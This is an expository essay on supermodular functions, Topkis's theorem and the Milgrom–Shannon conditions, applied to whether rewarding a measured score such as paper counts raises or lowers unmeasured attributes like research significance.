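# Supermodularity and Monotone Comparative Statics as a Test of Whether Attributes Complement or Compete

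## The question and the basic ideas of order

Monotone comparative statics is a branch of mathematical economics that studies when an optimal choice moves in a single direction as a feature of the problem changes. Its central idea is complementarity. For example, a firm with flexible machines may gain more from a wide product range than a firm with rigid ones, so a fall in the price of flexible machines should lead a firm to buy more of them and widen its range. Supermodular functions on lattices, a kind of ordered set, formalize this idea.

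The same mathematics applies to a practical problem with targets, in which someone rewards a quantity that is easy to count but also cares about things that nobody counts. The *optimiser* is the person, firm or machine that responds to the reward, the *measured score* is the counted quantity, and an *unmeasured attribute* is anything that people value but the score leaves out. The *weight on the score*, θ, is the strength of the reward. When θ rises, does the optimiser supply more or less of the unmeasured attribute? The question arises for schools, hospitals and companies, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies a version in which the optimiser is an AI system.

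### Papers and their significance

From 1995, Australian universities received part of their research funding according to how many papers they published. Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* puts the value of each new paper at between $761 and $1,061 in the years to 2000. Butler's (2003) *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it. The measured score was the paper count, and θ was the payment per paper. The unmeasured attribute was the significance of the work, since a trivial paper earned as much as an important one.

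Butler found in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that the country's share of the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles, had grown by 25% in a decade. But its citation impact fell from sixth among 11 OECD members in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap with ninth place was still widening. Lab Online reports from Butler's work that between 1995 and 2000 Australian academics doubled their output in the least prestigious quarter of journals and raised it by half in the next quarter, but by only 20% in the top two quarters.

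These figures are weaker evidence than they first seem. Output in the better journals also rose, so the number of well-placed papers grew even as the average paper declined, and any judgment of the change depends on which of the two one cares about. The fall to tenth place was also complete by 1993, before papers entered the formula. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer time series and concluded that Butler's main claims were wrong. Better data can narrow such a dispute, but a trend line alone, however long, does not show what the same researchers would have done at a different θ, which requires an account of how they choose.

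### Four ways for two things to go together

People who expect significance to rise with the paper count often say that the two "go together". The phrase can mean at least four different relations, which support different predictions about what happens when θ rises.

Two attributes can be positively correlated in past data even if they compete. Researchers with large grants and able students may write more papers, and better ones, than researchers without them, so quantity and significance rise together across the profession. If everyone were then paid more per paper, each researcher might move hours from hard problems to quick ones, and the significance of each researcher's work would fall. The earlier correlation came from differences in resources between researchers, which a higher payment per paper would not change.

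A direct effect, by contrast, occurs whatever the researcher intends. Writing papers may make a person better at research through practice, so that a higher paper count leads to more significant work. An experimenter could measure this effect by assigning paper quotas at random and holding everything else about the researchers' work fixed. Outside the experiment, the rest of their work can change too. A researcher who learns from writing may also spend less time on difficult questions, and the resulting loss of significance can outweigh the gain from practice.

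*Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) adopts the economist Francis Edgeworth's sense of complementarity, in which activities are complements if doing more of some of them increases the returns to doing more of the others. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to write an extra paper and whether to work deeply, and values neither at 0, the paper alone at 2, depth alone at 1, and both at 6. The extra paper is worth 2 if the researcher works shallowly and 5 if the researcher works deeply. Depth is worth 1 without the paper and 4 with it. Each therefore raises the gain from the other by 3. In general, if more of one thing raises the gain from another, the reverse also holds. For a smooth objective f(x, y), x and y are complements if the cross derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is nowhere negative. Where it is negative, more of one lowers the gain from the other, and the two are *substitutes*.

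Finally, two inputs are complements in the price sense if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheaper printers raise demand for ink. This definition is based on purchases, so it reflects every adjustment the buyer makes, including any that a limited budget requires.

Edgeworth's sense and the price sense can disagree. With utility u = xy, more x raises the marginal utility of y, yet a consumer whom we compensate to stay at the same utility buys less y when x becomes cheaper. Suppose both goods cost 1 and the consumer needs a utility of 16. The cheapest bundle is 4 of each. If the price of x drops to ¼, the cheapest bundle becomes 8 of x and 2 of y. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, showed that when there are only two goods, they are always substitutes in this compensated sense, because a consumer who takes more x must give up some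 y to stay at the same utility, whatever the sign of the cross derivative. The two senses can also disagree when there are more than two goods. *Quasi-linear preferences with Auspitz-Lieben-Pareto*, which uses a different name for Edgeworth's condition, cites a proof that if utility is strongly concave and all goods are complements in Edgeworth's sense, then all of them are compensated substitutes.

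Researchers on consumer demand still use both definitions, which *Structural models of complementary choices* (2014) calls "subtly different". Edgeworth's definition is the useful one for studying the effect of θ, because it describes the objective from which the optimiser's choices follow. From here on, "complements" and "substitutes" have Edgeworth's meaning.

### Order, join and meet

Edgeworth's definition relies only on the idea of "more," which must have a clear meaning when a choice has several parts. The definition doesn't require prices, distances or derivatives.

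A *partial order* is a relation "at least as high as" with three properties, which Sarver (2023) lists in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*: everything is at least as high as itself; if a is at least as high as b, and b is at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c; and two different things are never each at least as high as the other. It is partial because it may leave some pairs unranked. In the plane, one point usually counts as at least as high as another if it is at least as large in both coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is the number of papers and the second is their depth. Then the plans (1,3), one deep paper, and (2,1), two shallow ones, are unranked because each exceeds the other in one coordinate.

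The *join* of such a pair is the lowest point at or above both, found by taking the larger value in each coordinate. Here it is (2,3), two deep papers. The *meet* is the highest point at or below both, found by taking the smaller values. Here it is (1,1), one shallow paper. A *lattice* is a partially ordered set in which every pair has a join and a meet within the set. The plane is a lattice under this order. So is the collection of all subsets of a given set, where "higher" means "contains", the join of two subsets is their union and the meet is their intersection. This second lattice can represent a manager's choice of which of a dozen working practices to adopt, which has no natural numerical scale.

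Optimisers can rarely choose from the whole plane, so the shape of the feasible set matters too. A *sublattice* is a subset of a lattice that contains the join and the meet of any two of its points. The pair {(1,3), (2,1)} is not a sublattice because it lacks the join, (2,3), and the meet, (1,1). Adding those two points makes it one. A subset can be a lattice under the same order without being a sublattice. In the set {(1,1), (1,3), (2,1), (3,3)}, the lowest point above both (1,3) and (2,1) is (3,3), so the set is a lattice, but it is not a sublattice because their join in the plane, (2,3), is missing.

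Milgrom and Roberts explain that when the feasible set is a sublattice, raising some variables never prevents a decision maker from raising the others. It may even require raising them, as when a factory cannot widen its product line without first training its workers more broadly. By contrast, if the only feasible plans are (1,3) and (2,1), whoever wants the second paper must give up depth.

Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, gives two examples that differ by a single sign. The points with x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 form a sublattice. The first variable can exceed the second by at most one, so anyone who wants more of the first may have to take more of the second as well. The points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 do not form a sublattice, because (1,0) and (0,1) satisfy the inequality but their join (1,1) does not. Budget constraints have this second form, as does a researcher's working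 week, since hours spent on one paper are not available for another. Complementarity can therefore hold or fail in either the objective or the constraints. Two attributes *compete* when more of one leads the optimiser to choose less of the other. This happens if they are substitutes in the objective, but it may also happen simply because they draw on one budget.

### Comparative statics and its older method

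Comparative statics compares the optimal choices before and after a change, ignoring the path between them. In the simplest case, an optimiser picks a number x to maximise f(x, θ), and the aim is to find the sign of θ's effect on the best x.

For most of the twentieth century economists did this with the implicit function theorem. Sarver sets out the assumptions: an optimum exists for every θ, f has continuous second derivatives, f is strictly concave in x (so that the optimum is unique), and the optimum lies in the interior of the permitted range. At such an optimum the slope ∂f/∂x is zero. It must still be zero after θ changes a little, so one can differentiate that equation and rearrange:

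dx/dθ = −(∂²f/∂x∂θ) / (∂²f/∂x²).

Concavity makes the denominator negative, so x rises with θ exactly when the cross derivative in the numerator is positive.

With two choices, the same steps answer the question about unmeasured attributes if the assumptions hold. Let s be the measured score and a the unmeasured attribute, and let the optimiser maximise θs + g(s, a), where g includes the costs of both and any private interest the optimiser has in a. Write B for the cross derivative ∂²g/∂s∂a, and D for (∂²g/∂s²)(∂²g/∂a²) − B². The method requires strict concavity in a form that makes D positive. Then da/dθ = B/D, so the unrewarded attribute rises with θ if it complements the score (B > 0) and falls if it is a substitute (B < 0).

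Suppose g = 6a − s² − a² + bsa, where 6a is the researcher's own taste for significant work and b is the strength of the interaction. If b = 1, an increase in θ from 6 to 9 moves the best plan from 6 papers with significance 6 to 8 papers with significance 7. If b = −1, the same increase moves it from 2 papers with significance 2 to 4 papers with significance 1. The two cases differ only in the interaction, since the reward, the costs of each activity alone and the private taste are the same in both.

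The formula can give the wrong answer when its assumptions fail. Suppose each further unit of output costs less than the one before, so that an optimiser choosing x between 0 and 1 receives θx − 2x + x². The optimum is 0 when θ is below 1 and 1 when θ is above it, so output jumps up as the reward rises. The formula instead gives dx/dθ = −½, because it is applied at x = 1 − θ/2, where the slope is zero but the payoff is at a minimum. At θ = 1 both ends are optimal, so there is no single best choice to differentiate. The formula also assumes that the slope is zero at the optimum, which need not be true at either end. Choices that come in whole units, such as whether to submit a paper, have no slope.

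The assumptions can be unnecessary even where they hold. Sarver considers a monopolist whose marginal cost falls. Applying the formula requires profit to be concave in output, and a standard way to ensure this is to assume that the demand curve is concave, which Sarver regards as unrealistic. But the cross derivative that determines the direction of the change involves only the cost function, so the conclusion that output rises requires no restriction on demand.

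### How the order-based theory developed

Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, traces the idea of complementarity to Edgeworth's work of 1881. In 1934, Hicks and Allen objected that a consumer's utility function is only an index of preference. Another index can rank every bundle the same way but have a cross derivative of the opposite sign, so they concluded that economists must reject a definition of complementarity based on that sign. The objection is serious for consumers but much weaker where the objective is profit or pay, which are measured in money.

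Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott, working in operations research, developed the mathematics that allowed the idea to be stated without derivatives. Their work in the 1960s was unpublished and included Topkis's thesis of 1968. Topkis's 1978 paper, *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, gave general conditions under which optimal solutions rise with a parameter, even when the constraints change along with the objective. (Minimising a submodular function is equivalent to maximising its negative, which is supermodular.) Economists widely adopted the method after Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used it to explain why firms that left mass production changed their equipment, product range and organisation together. Their 1994 essay applied the idea to Japan and argued that foreign firms which copied one Japanese practice at a time were disappointed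 because each practice depended on the others. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the set of optimal choices to move in one direction. The condition depends only on how the objective ranks the options, which partly answers the complaint of 1934.

Theorists are still loosening the requirements. In *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, Amir and Rietzke (2025) consider comparisons between just two situations, such as a firm under a tax and the same firm under a subsidy. The firm's choices need not reinforce one another in either situation, as long as they do so under some third objective that lies, in a precise sense, between the firm's objectives in the two situations, such as its profit with no policy.

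## Supermodular functions and Topkis's theorem

Topkis's theorem gives the direction in which an optimal choice moves when a parameter changes. It does not need most of the assumptions behind the implicit function method, so it also applies to choices in whole units, costs that jump, and problems with several optima. It relies on the objective being supermodular and having increasing differences, and on the shape of the feasible set.

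### Supermodularity and increasing differences

Let x and x′ be two plans in a lattice, and write x∨x′ for their join and x∧x′ for their meet. A function f is *supermodular* if every such pair satisfies

f(x∨x′) + f(x∧x′) ≥ f(x) + f(x′).

For the earlier plans of one deep paper, (1,3), and two shallow ones, (2,1), the inequality becomes f(2,3) + f(1,1) ≥ f(1,3) + f(2,1). Moving two terms across gives

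f(2,3) − f(1,3) ≥ f(2,1) − f(1,1).

The left side is the gain from a second paper when the work is deep, and the right side is the same gain when the work is shallow. Supermodularity is therefore Edgeworth's complementarity, stated without derivatives. If the inequality is reversed for every pair, f is *submodular* and the components of the plan are substitutes.

The inequality restricts a function only at unranked pairs. If x is at least as high as x′, their join is x and their meet is x′, so the two sides are equal. Any two numbers on a line are ranked, so every function of a single variable is supermodular, as Yildiz notes in the lecture slides *Supermodularity*.

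Supermodularity does not restrict the curvature of the objective in any one variable. The join and meet of two plans contain the same two values of each coordinate as the original plans, in different combinations. A cost that depends on only one coordinate therefore contributes the same amount to both sides of the inequality and cancels. The objective stays supermodular whether the cost of writing papers rises at an increasing rate, rises at a decreasing rate, or includes a large fixed charge for the first paper.

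*Increasing differences* describes how two variables interact when they may play different roles, such as a choice x and a parameter t. A function f has increasing differences in (x; t) if, for any x′ above x, the gain f(x′, t) − f(x, t) never falls as t rises. As with Edgeworth's complements, the condition is symmetric, so the gain from raising t also never falls as x rises. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) notes that this definition uses no joins or meets, so x and t can come from any ordered sets.

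When each component of a plan is a number and the components can vary independently, f is supermodular exactly when it has increasing differences in every pair of components, with the others held constant. Supermodularity implies increasing differences because varying only two components is a special case. Yildiz proves the converse by raising one component at a time.

An example with three components shows how the proof works. Suppose a plan lists the number of papers, their depth and the amount of data the researcher shares, and let x = (2,1,2) and x′ = (1,3,1). The join is (2,3,2) and the meet is (1,1,1). Moving from x′ to the join raises papers from 1 to 2 and then data from 1 to 2, with depth fixed at 3. Moving from the meet to x makes the same two increases in the same order, with depth fixed at 1. By increasing differences, each increase raises f by at least as much at depth 3 as at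 depth 1. Adding the two resulting inequalities gives f(x∨x′) − f(x′) ≥ f(x) − f(x∧x′), which is the supermodular inequality.

This equivalence greatly reduces the checking required. A manager who can adopt or reject each of twelve working practices has 4,096 possible plans, which form nearly eight million unranked pairs. Checking practices two at a time takes 67,584 comparisons, one for each of the 66 pairs of practices under each of the 1,024 possible settings of the other ten.

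If f is smooth, Sarver states the test as ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of different components, at every point. This works because integrating the cross derivative over a rectangle with sides from x to x′ and from t to t′ gives f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) − f(x′, t) + f(x, t), which increasing differences require to be non-negative. The test does not use the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ², which measure each variable's own curvature.

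When x is a bundle of choices, a function can have increasing differences in x and a parameter without being supermodular. Increasing differences restrict how the parameter interacts with each choice, but not how the choices interact with one another. *Supermodular Games* (Yildiz 2024) gives the general rule that a function on a product of lattices is supermodular if and only if it has increasing differences between the lattices and is supermodular within each of them.

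### Comparing sets of optimal choices

An optimisation problem can have several optimal choices, so to say that the optimum "rises" we need a way to rank sets. In the *strong set order*, a set B is at least as high as a set A if, for every x in A and every x′ in B, the join x∨x′ belongs to B and the meet x∧x′ belongs to A.

Yildiz illustrates the order with sets of numbers, where the join of two numbers is the larger and the meet is the smaller. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as high as {0, 1, 2, 3}. It is not at least as high as {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5}, even though each of its members exceeds the corresponding member there. The join of 1 from {1, 2, 3, 4} and 1.5 from the other set is 1.5, which is not in {1, 2, 3, 4}.

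If two sets of numbers are ranked this way and each has a largest and a smallest member, the higher set's largest member is at least as large as the lower set's, and the same holds for the smallest members. But some members of the higher set can be smaller than some members of the lower one, so an optimiser's choice can fall even when the optimal set rises. For example, an optimiser could choose 3 when the optimal set is {0, 1, 2, 3} and then 2 when it becomes {1, 2, 3, 4}, if it breaks the tie differently the second time.

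A stricter condition removes this possibility. *Lecture 5*, from a course at the University of Wisconsin, shows for a single choice variable that if the gain from a higher choice strictly increases with the parameter, every optimum at the higher parameter value is at least as high as every optimum at the lower one. The choice may still stay the same. In the lecture's example, the payoff is tx when x is at most zero and (t − 3)x when x is positive, and the kink at x = 0 makes zero the best choice at both t = 1 and t = 2. Results of this kind show that a choice does not fall, but proving that it strictly rises requires further assumptions.

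### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that an optimiser chooses x from a set S to maximise f(x, θ). Topkis's theorem requires that f is supermodular in x at every θ, that f has increasing differences in (x; θ), and that S is a sublattice. Under these conditions, the set of optimal choices rises with θ in the strong set order. If the optimum is unique at each θ, none of its components falls as θ rises.

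The proof, which follows Sarver, compares a parameter value θ with a higher value θ′. Let x be any optimal choice at θ and x′ any optimal choice at θ′. Because S is a sublattice, it contains both x∨x′ and x∧x′. The proof then chains four inequalities together.

- 0 ≤ f(x, θ) − f(x∧x′, θ), because x is optimal at θ and the meet was also available.
- f(x, θ) − f(x∧x′, θ) ≤ f(x∨x′, θ) − f(x′, θ), because f is supermodular in x.
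- f(x∨x′, θ) − f(x′, θ) ≤ f(x∨x′, θ′) − f(x′, θ′), by increasing differences, since the join is at least as high as x′.
- f(x∨x′, θ′) − f(x′, θ′) ≤ 0, because x′ is optimal at θ′ and the join was also available.

The chain of inequalities begins and ends at zero, so every expression in it equals zero. The meet is therefore as good as x at θ, and the join is as good as x′ at θ′, so both are optimal, as the strong set order requires.

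The proof does not use derivatives or assume concavity or a unique or interior optimum. The theorem therefore covers the earlier case in which output jumped from 0 to 1 and the implicit function formula gave the wrong sign. The optimal sets in that case, {0}, {0, 1} and {1}, rise in the strong set order. The theorem does not establish that an optimum exists, which requires a separate argument, usually from continuity and a bounded feasible set.

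The sublattice requirement follows from how the strong set order ranks sets. Yildiz proves a version of the theorem in which the feasible set changes with the parameter, and the new set must be at least as high as the old one in that order. If the feasible set is constant, it must be at least as high as itself, which is true only if it contains the joins and meets of its members, that is, only if it is a sublattice.

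*Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) lists some common sublattices: boxes, in which each variable has its own upper and lower limit; grids of whole numbers; and half-planes whose boundary does not slope downwards. A budget set is not a sublattice.

Increasing differences between the choices and the parameter are not enough without supermodularity. Sarver shows this with the objective

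3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

Each unit increase in t directly raises the marginal return to x by 3 and to y by 1, but the cross derivative between x and y is −2. The optimum is x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6, so y falls as t rises. If t sets an employer's pay for both activities, raising it from 1 to 2 increases x from 0.5 to about 1.33 and reduces y from 0.5 to about 0.33.

Sarver explains the result by imagining two managers, one choosing x and the other y, who each respond to the other's latest decision. When t rises, both expand. If each activity lowers the return to the other, both managers then cut back, which encourages them to expand again. The signs of the interactions alone do not determine where these adjustments end. Supermodularity removes the ambiguity because in this case each manager's expansion gives the other a reason to expand further.

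The theorem does not require the parameters to complement each other. If an employer sets both a bonus and a training budget, it does not matter whether one makes the other more effective, because the optimiser, here the worker, chooses neither. Milgrom and Shannon also show that weaker conditions on the objective are enough, based only on how it ranks the options.

### Measured effort and an unmeasured attribute

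Now let a be the effort that goes into the measured score and y the unmeasured attribute. (In the earlier formula the letter a stood for the attribute.) Both can be any number from zero upwards. The optimiser maximises

θa + y + γay − (a² + y²)/2.

The term θa is the reward for the score, and the standalone term y is the optimiser's private interest in the attribute. The squared terms are the costs. The coefficient γ is the cross derivative between a and y, so it measures how much an extra unit of one adds to the marginal return to the other.

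At an interior optimum, both slopes are zero, which gives a = θ + γy and y = 1 + γa. For γ between −1 and 1, the solution is

a = (θ + γ)/(1 − γ²) and y = (1 + γθ)/(1 − γ²).

| | a, y at θ = 1 | a, y at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 2, 2 | 3.33, 2.67 |
| γ = −0.5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 2, 0 |

Strengthening the reward increases the unrewarded attribute when γ = 0.5 and reduces it to zero when γ = −0.5. Measured effort rises by 4/3 in both cases, so we could not distinguish them from the score alone.

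The table's figures come from a series of adjustments. Suppose γ = 0.5 and θ rises by 1. If y stayed the same, a would rise by 1. The extra effort raises the marginal return to y, so y rises by 0.5. That raises the marginal return to a, so a rises by another 0.25, and y then rises by another 0.125. Over all rounds, the increases in a add up to 4/3 and those in y to 2/3. Amir and Rietzke describe the general theorem in similar terms. Increasing differences make the direct effect of the parameter positive, and complementarity among the choices ensures that the indirect effects reinforce it.

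With γ = −0.5, each adjustment is the same size as with γ = 0.5, but the adjustments in y are negative. Effort a rises by 1, y falls by 0.5, and the smaller y makes effort more attractive, so a rises by another 0.25. The feedback still strengthens the response of a, because each round multiplies the change in a by γ twice and the signs cancel. Each change in y contains an odd number of factors of γ, so y moves in the direction of γ's sign.

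Topkis's theorem gives the same directions of change without requiring an explicit solution. The cross derivative between a and θ is 1 and that between y and θ is 0, so the objective has increasing differences in (a, y) and θ for any γ. The feasible set is a sublattice. The remaining condition, supermodularity in a and y, holds when γ ≥ 0.

When γ is negative, one can treat −y, the amount of neglect, as the choice. More effort then raises the return to neglect, so effort and neglect are complements and both rise with θ. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) use the same device in *Strategic complementarity in games* to turn a two-player game of substitutes into one of complements. They also warn that most games qualify as games of complements if a researcher may construct the order after seeing the outcome, which makes the classification of little use. Likewise, a researcher must commit to the sign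 of the interaction before making a prediction about an unmeasured attribute.

The relabelling works here because θ has no direct effect on y. It fails in Sarver's example because t directly raises the marginal return to y, and would therefore lower the marginal return to −y.

When substitution is strong, the optimiser can abandon the attribute all at once. Suppose γ = −2, which makes the objective no longer concave. The best plan is a = 0 and y = 1 for θ below 1, and a = θ and y = 0 for θ above 1, so y drops from 1 to 0 as the reward θ passes 1. The interior formula again has the wrong sign, with dy/dθ = γ/(1 − γ²) = 2/3. Applying the theorem to a and −y gives the correct direction.

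### Rewarding the score and fixing it by decree

An authority that wants more measured effort can raise θ, or it can require a higher level of a and let the optimiser choose y. For example, a university might pay more per paper, or it might set a quota that each researcher must meet exactly. Raising θ changes the objective, while the quota fixes one of the choice variables, so the comparative statics of the two policies have different conditions.

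Under a decree, a is a parameter and y is the only choice. A function of one variable is automatically supermodular, so Topkis's theorem requires only increasing differences between y and a, and a feasible range for y that does not move down as a rises. The reward does not affect how y responds, because the optimiser cannot change the amount earned. If there are several unmeasured attributes, the objective must also be supermodular in them, because they adjust together.

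In the example, y = 1 + γa when a decree sets a. With γ = 0.5, raising a from 2 to 3 raises y from 2 to 2.5. With γ = −0.5, raising a from 0.67 to 1.67 lowers y from 0.67 to 0.17.

When the authority raises θ instead, the optimiser chooses a and y together. The theorem then requires the objective to be supermodular in (a, y) and to have increasing differences between each choice and θ. The set of feasible plans (a, y) must also be a sublattice. If θ enters the objective only through the reward θa, the increasing-differences condition holds automatically.

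The response of a on its own needs even less. Write the objective as θa + g(a, y), and let (a, y) be optimal at θ and (a′, y′) at a higher value θ′. Each plan is at least as good as the other at its own reward:

θa + g(a, y) ≥ θa′ + g(a′, y′),

θ′a′ + g(a′, y′) ≥ θ′a + g(a, y).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (θ′ − θ)(a′ − a) ≥ 0, so a does not fall. This argument requires no complementarity and works for any fixed feasible set. Sarver similarly finds that a firm's output does not fall when its output price rises, whatever the production technology. A stronger reward therefore never reduces the measured quantity, and complementarity matters for how the other quantities change.

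A reward of the form θa affects y only through a, so rewarding a and setting it by decree lead to the same y whenever they lead to the same a. With γ = 0.5, raising θ from 1 to 2 moves a to 3.33 and y to 2.67, and a decree of a = 3.33 would produce the same y.

The policies can have opposite effects on y if the reward also acts on y directly. Suppose γ = 0.5, but payment weakens the researcher's own interest in significant work, so that the coefficient on y drops from 1 to 0.4 when θ rises from 1 to 2. The optimum (a, y) moves from (2, 2) to about (2.93, 1.87). Effort rises and the attribute falls, although the two are complements. A decree that set a at 2.93 and left θ at 1 would have raised y to about 2.47. Increasing differences between y and a hold in both cases, but increasing differences between y and θ fail under the reward. Someone could thus find a real complementarity in an experiment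 with quotas and still be wrong in using it to predict the effect of a bonus.

### When adjustment is costly or slow

Topkis's theorem compares two optima and assumes that the optimiser can move freely between them. In practice, laboratories take time to build, and habits are hard to change. Dekel and colleagues study an optimiser who starts from an old optimum and incurs a penalty for leaving it. One of their leading cases is the objective φ(x) + θ·x, where φ is supermodular and θ·x sums a reward for each component of x. The reward for a single score is a θ·x term with zero weight on the unmeasured attributes.

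Dekel and colleagues find that adjustment costs do not alter the direction of change if they meet a weak condition. For any set of upward and downward adjustments, cancelling either all the upward ones or all the downward ones must not raise the cost. Fixed costs, quadratic costs and outright limits that permit no change can all satisfy this condition. They give the exception of a firm that can swap price menus between its branches for free but must pay to print new ones. Cancelling only the price rises would require menus the firm does not have, so the smaller adjustment would cost more. Their theorem guarantees that some optimal choice is at least as high as the starting point, and mild further assumptions extend this to every optimal choice.

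They also prove a general form of what economists call the *Le Chatelier principle*, that the long-run response is at least as large as the short-run response. This requires a somewhat stronger condition, that bringing any single adjustment closer to zero never raises the adjustment cost. In the quadratic example with γ = −0.5, suppose θ rises from 1 to 2 and y cannot change at first. Then a initially rises from 0.67 to 1.67 while y remains at 0.67. Once y can adjust, a reaches 2 and y falls to 0. Most of the gain in the score comes before y falls, so an evaluator who measured both soon after the reform would see only the gain.

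## What depends on rankings and what depends on scale

An optimiser chooses the feasible option it ranks highest, so doubling every payoff, or replacing each positive payoff with its logarithm, does not change the choice. But Topkis's theorem requires supermodularity, which is defined by adding and subtracting payoffs and so depends on their exact values. A change of scale can therefore alter the interaction between two attributes without affecting any choice, which is the difficulty behind Hicks and Allen's 1934 objection.

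If a and y can each be 1 or 2, raising a from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the product ay when y is 1 and adds 2 when y is 2, so the product is supermodular. Its logarithm is log a + log y, so the gain in the logarithm from raising a does not depend on y. The sum a + y has no interaction, but its exponential, eᵃeʸ, is supermodular, and the square root of the sum is submodular. All three functions of a + y rank every pair of plans identically.

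Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, call a property of a function *ordinal* if it still holds after any strictly increasing transformation of the function's values. They call it *cardinal* if it still holds after multiplying those values by a positive constant and adding any constant. Supermodularity is cardinal but not ordinal, whereas a prediction about which option an optimiser will choose is ordinal. Topkis's conditions can guarantee such a prediction, but they cannot be necessary for it, since two objectives can lead to the same choices even when only one is supermodular.

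### Conditions on rankings

Milgrom and Shannon replaced both of Topkis's conditions on the objective with ordinal ones. A function f is *quasisupermodular* if, for any two plans x and x′,

f(x) ≥ f(x∧x′) implies f(x∨x′) ≥ f(x′),

and the same holds with > in place of both ≥ signs. For the plans of two shallow papers, (2,1), and one deep paper, (1,3), this means that if a second paper pays when the work is shallow, it also pays when the work is deep. The gain may be smaller for deep work, as long as it is still a gain. Every supermodular function is quasisupermodular, because supermodularity makes the gain at the higher level at least as large.

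*Single crossing* weakens increasing differences in the same way. If the gain from moving from x to a higher plan is nonnegative at θ, it must also be nonnegative at every higher θ′, and if it is positive at θ, it must be positive at θ′. Plotted against θ, the gain can cross zero only once, from below. Gains of −1, 5 and 2 at θ = 1, 2 and 3 satisfy single crossing but not increasing differences, since the gain falls from 5 to 2.

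By the Milgrom–Shannon theorem, the set of optimal choices rises, in the strong set order, with both θ and the feasible set S if and only if f is quasisupermodular in x at every θ and has the single crossing property in (x; θ).

The proof that the conditions are sufficient resembles that of Topkis's theorem, but it uses only the signs of gains. Let x be optimal in S at θ, and let x′ be optimal in a higher set S′ at a higher value θ′. By the strong set order, the meet x∧x′ is in S and the join x∨x′ is in S′. At θ, x is at least as good as the meet, so quasisupermodularity implies that the join is at least as good as x′. By single crossing, this also holds at θ′, so the join is optimal in S′ there. The meet must also be optimal in S at θ, because otherwise each comparison would be strict and the join would beat x′ at θ′, contradicting the optimality of x′.

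### What "necessary" covers

The proof of necessity uses feasible sets chosen to expose a failure. If single crossing fails, some move from a lower plan to a higher one is worth making at θ but not at a higher θ′. An optimiser who can choose only between those two plans will move down as θ rises. Suppose instead that quasisupermodularity fails because a second paper is worth writing when the work is shallow but not when it is deep. A university first requires shallow work and later deep work, letting the researcher write one paper or two in either case. The feasible set rises, but the number of papers falls.

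By the theorem, therefore, the conditions are necessary for the prediction to hold on every feasible sublattice. If they fail, the prediction is wrong for some feasible sublattice, but the optimiser may not face that one. Kukushkin (2009), in *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, notes that in any single problem the optimum may rise "by accident".

Kukushkin gives an example with four plans, which can represent a researcher's choice of whether to write an extra paper and whether to work deeply. Doing neither is always worth 0. At the low parameter value, the paper alone is worth 3, depth alone 4, and both together 0. At the high value, they are worth 6, 5 and 4. Every upward move is more attractive at the high value, yet the optimum switches from depth alone to the paper alone. If doing both were worth 7 at the high value, the optimum would rise from depth alone to both. The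 low-value objective fails quasisupermodularity in either case, so we can't tell from that failure alone whether the optimum will still include depth.

The prediction can also hold when single crossing fails. Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, study a firm that builds a plant before it knows demand. Suppose the product sells for 1 and each unit of capacity costs 0.2. In one state, demand is 10 and each unit costs 0.1 to make. In the other, demand is 20 and each unit costs 0.7 to make. The best capacity equals demand in each state, so it rises from 10 to 20. But a plant with capacity 40 earns 1 in the low-demand state and loses 2 in the high-demand state. If the firm could choose only between that plant and no plant, it would build when demand was low and not when demand was high. Single crossing therefore fails for this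 pair of options, although a firm free to choose any capacity would choose neither.

### Weaker conditions for narrower predictions

Several theorists have weakened the requirements by settling for a weaker conclusion than the Milgrom–Shannon theorem's. Amir and Rietzke do this for the earlier comparison of two situations by placing a third objective, f_c, between the objectives f₀ and f₁. Any upward move that is worthwhile under f₀ must also be worthwhile under f_c, and any that is worthwhile under f_c must also be worthwhile under f₁. If f_c is quasisupermodular, the optimal choices under f₁ are at least as high as those under f₀, even if neither f₀ nor f₁ is quasisupermodular. The sufficiency proof needs only a small change. An upward move that is worthwhile under f₀ is worthwhile under f_c, quasisupermodularity carries the gain from the lower pair of plans to the higher pair under f_c,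 and the move is then also worthwhile under f₁. In the version of Kukushkin's example where both activities together are worth 7, the high-value objective is quasisupermodular and can serve as f_c.

This result is useful because adding a reward can destroy quasisupermodularity. Suppose a researcher values the extra paper alone at −1, depth alone at 5, both at 2 and neither at 0. This ranking is quasisupermodular because depth always raises the value and the paper always lowers it. A bonus of 2 for the paper changes the values to 1, 5, 4 and 0, so adding the paper now raises the value of shallow work but lowers the value of deep work. Amir and Rietzke's theorem can still compare a bonus with a fine, because the objective without either lies between the objectives with each. The theorem also shows that a polluting firm's output and research spending are both at least as high under a research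 subsidy as under an emissions tax. But if θ rises from one positive value to another, the objective at θ = 0 no longer lies between the two objectives being compared.

Suppose the reward depends only on the score, so that the objective is θa + g(a, y), where y is the unmeasured attribute. Suppose also that the optimum is unique and the range of y does not depend on a. As shown earlier, a higher θ never lowers a. At any given a, the reward is the same for every y, so it does not affect how the optimiser ranks values of y. If g has single crossing in (y; a), then y cannot fall as θ rises, even when the reward makes the whole objective lose quasisupermodularity. In the example, a bonus of 4 leads the researcher to add the paper and keep the depth.

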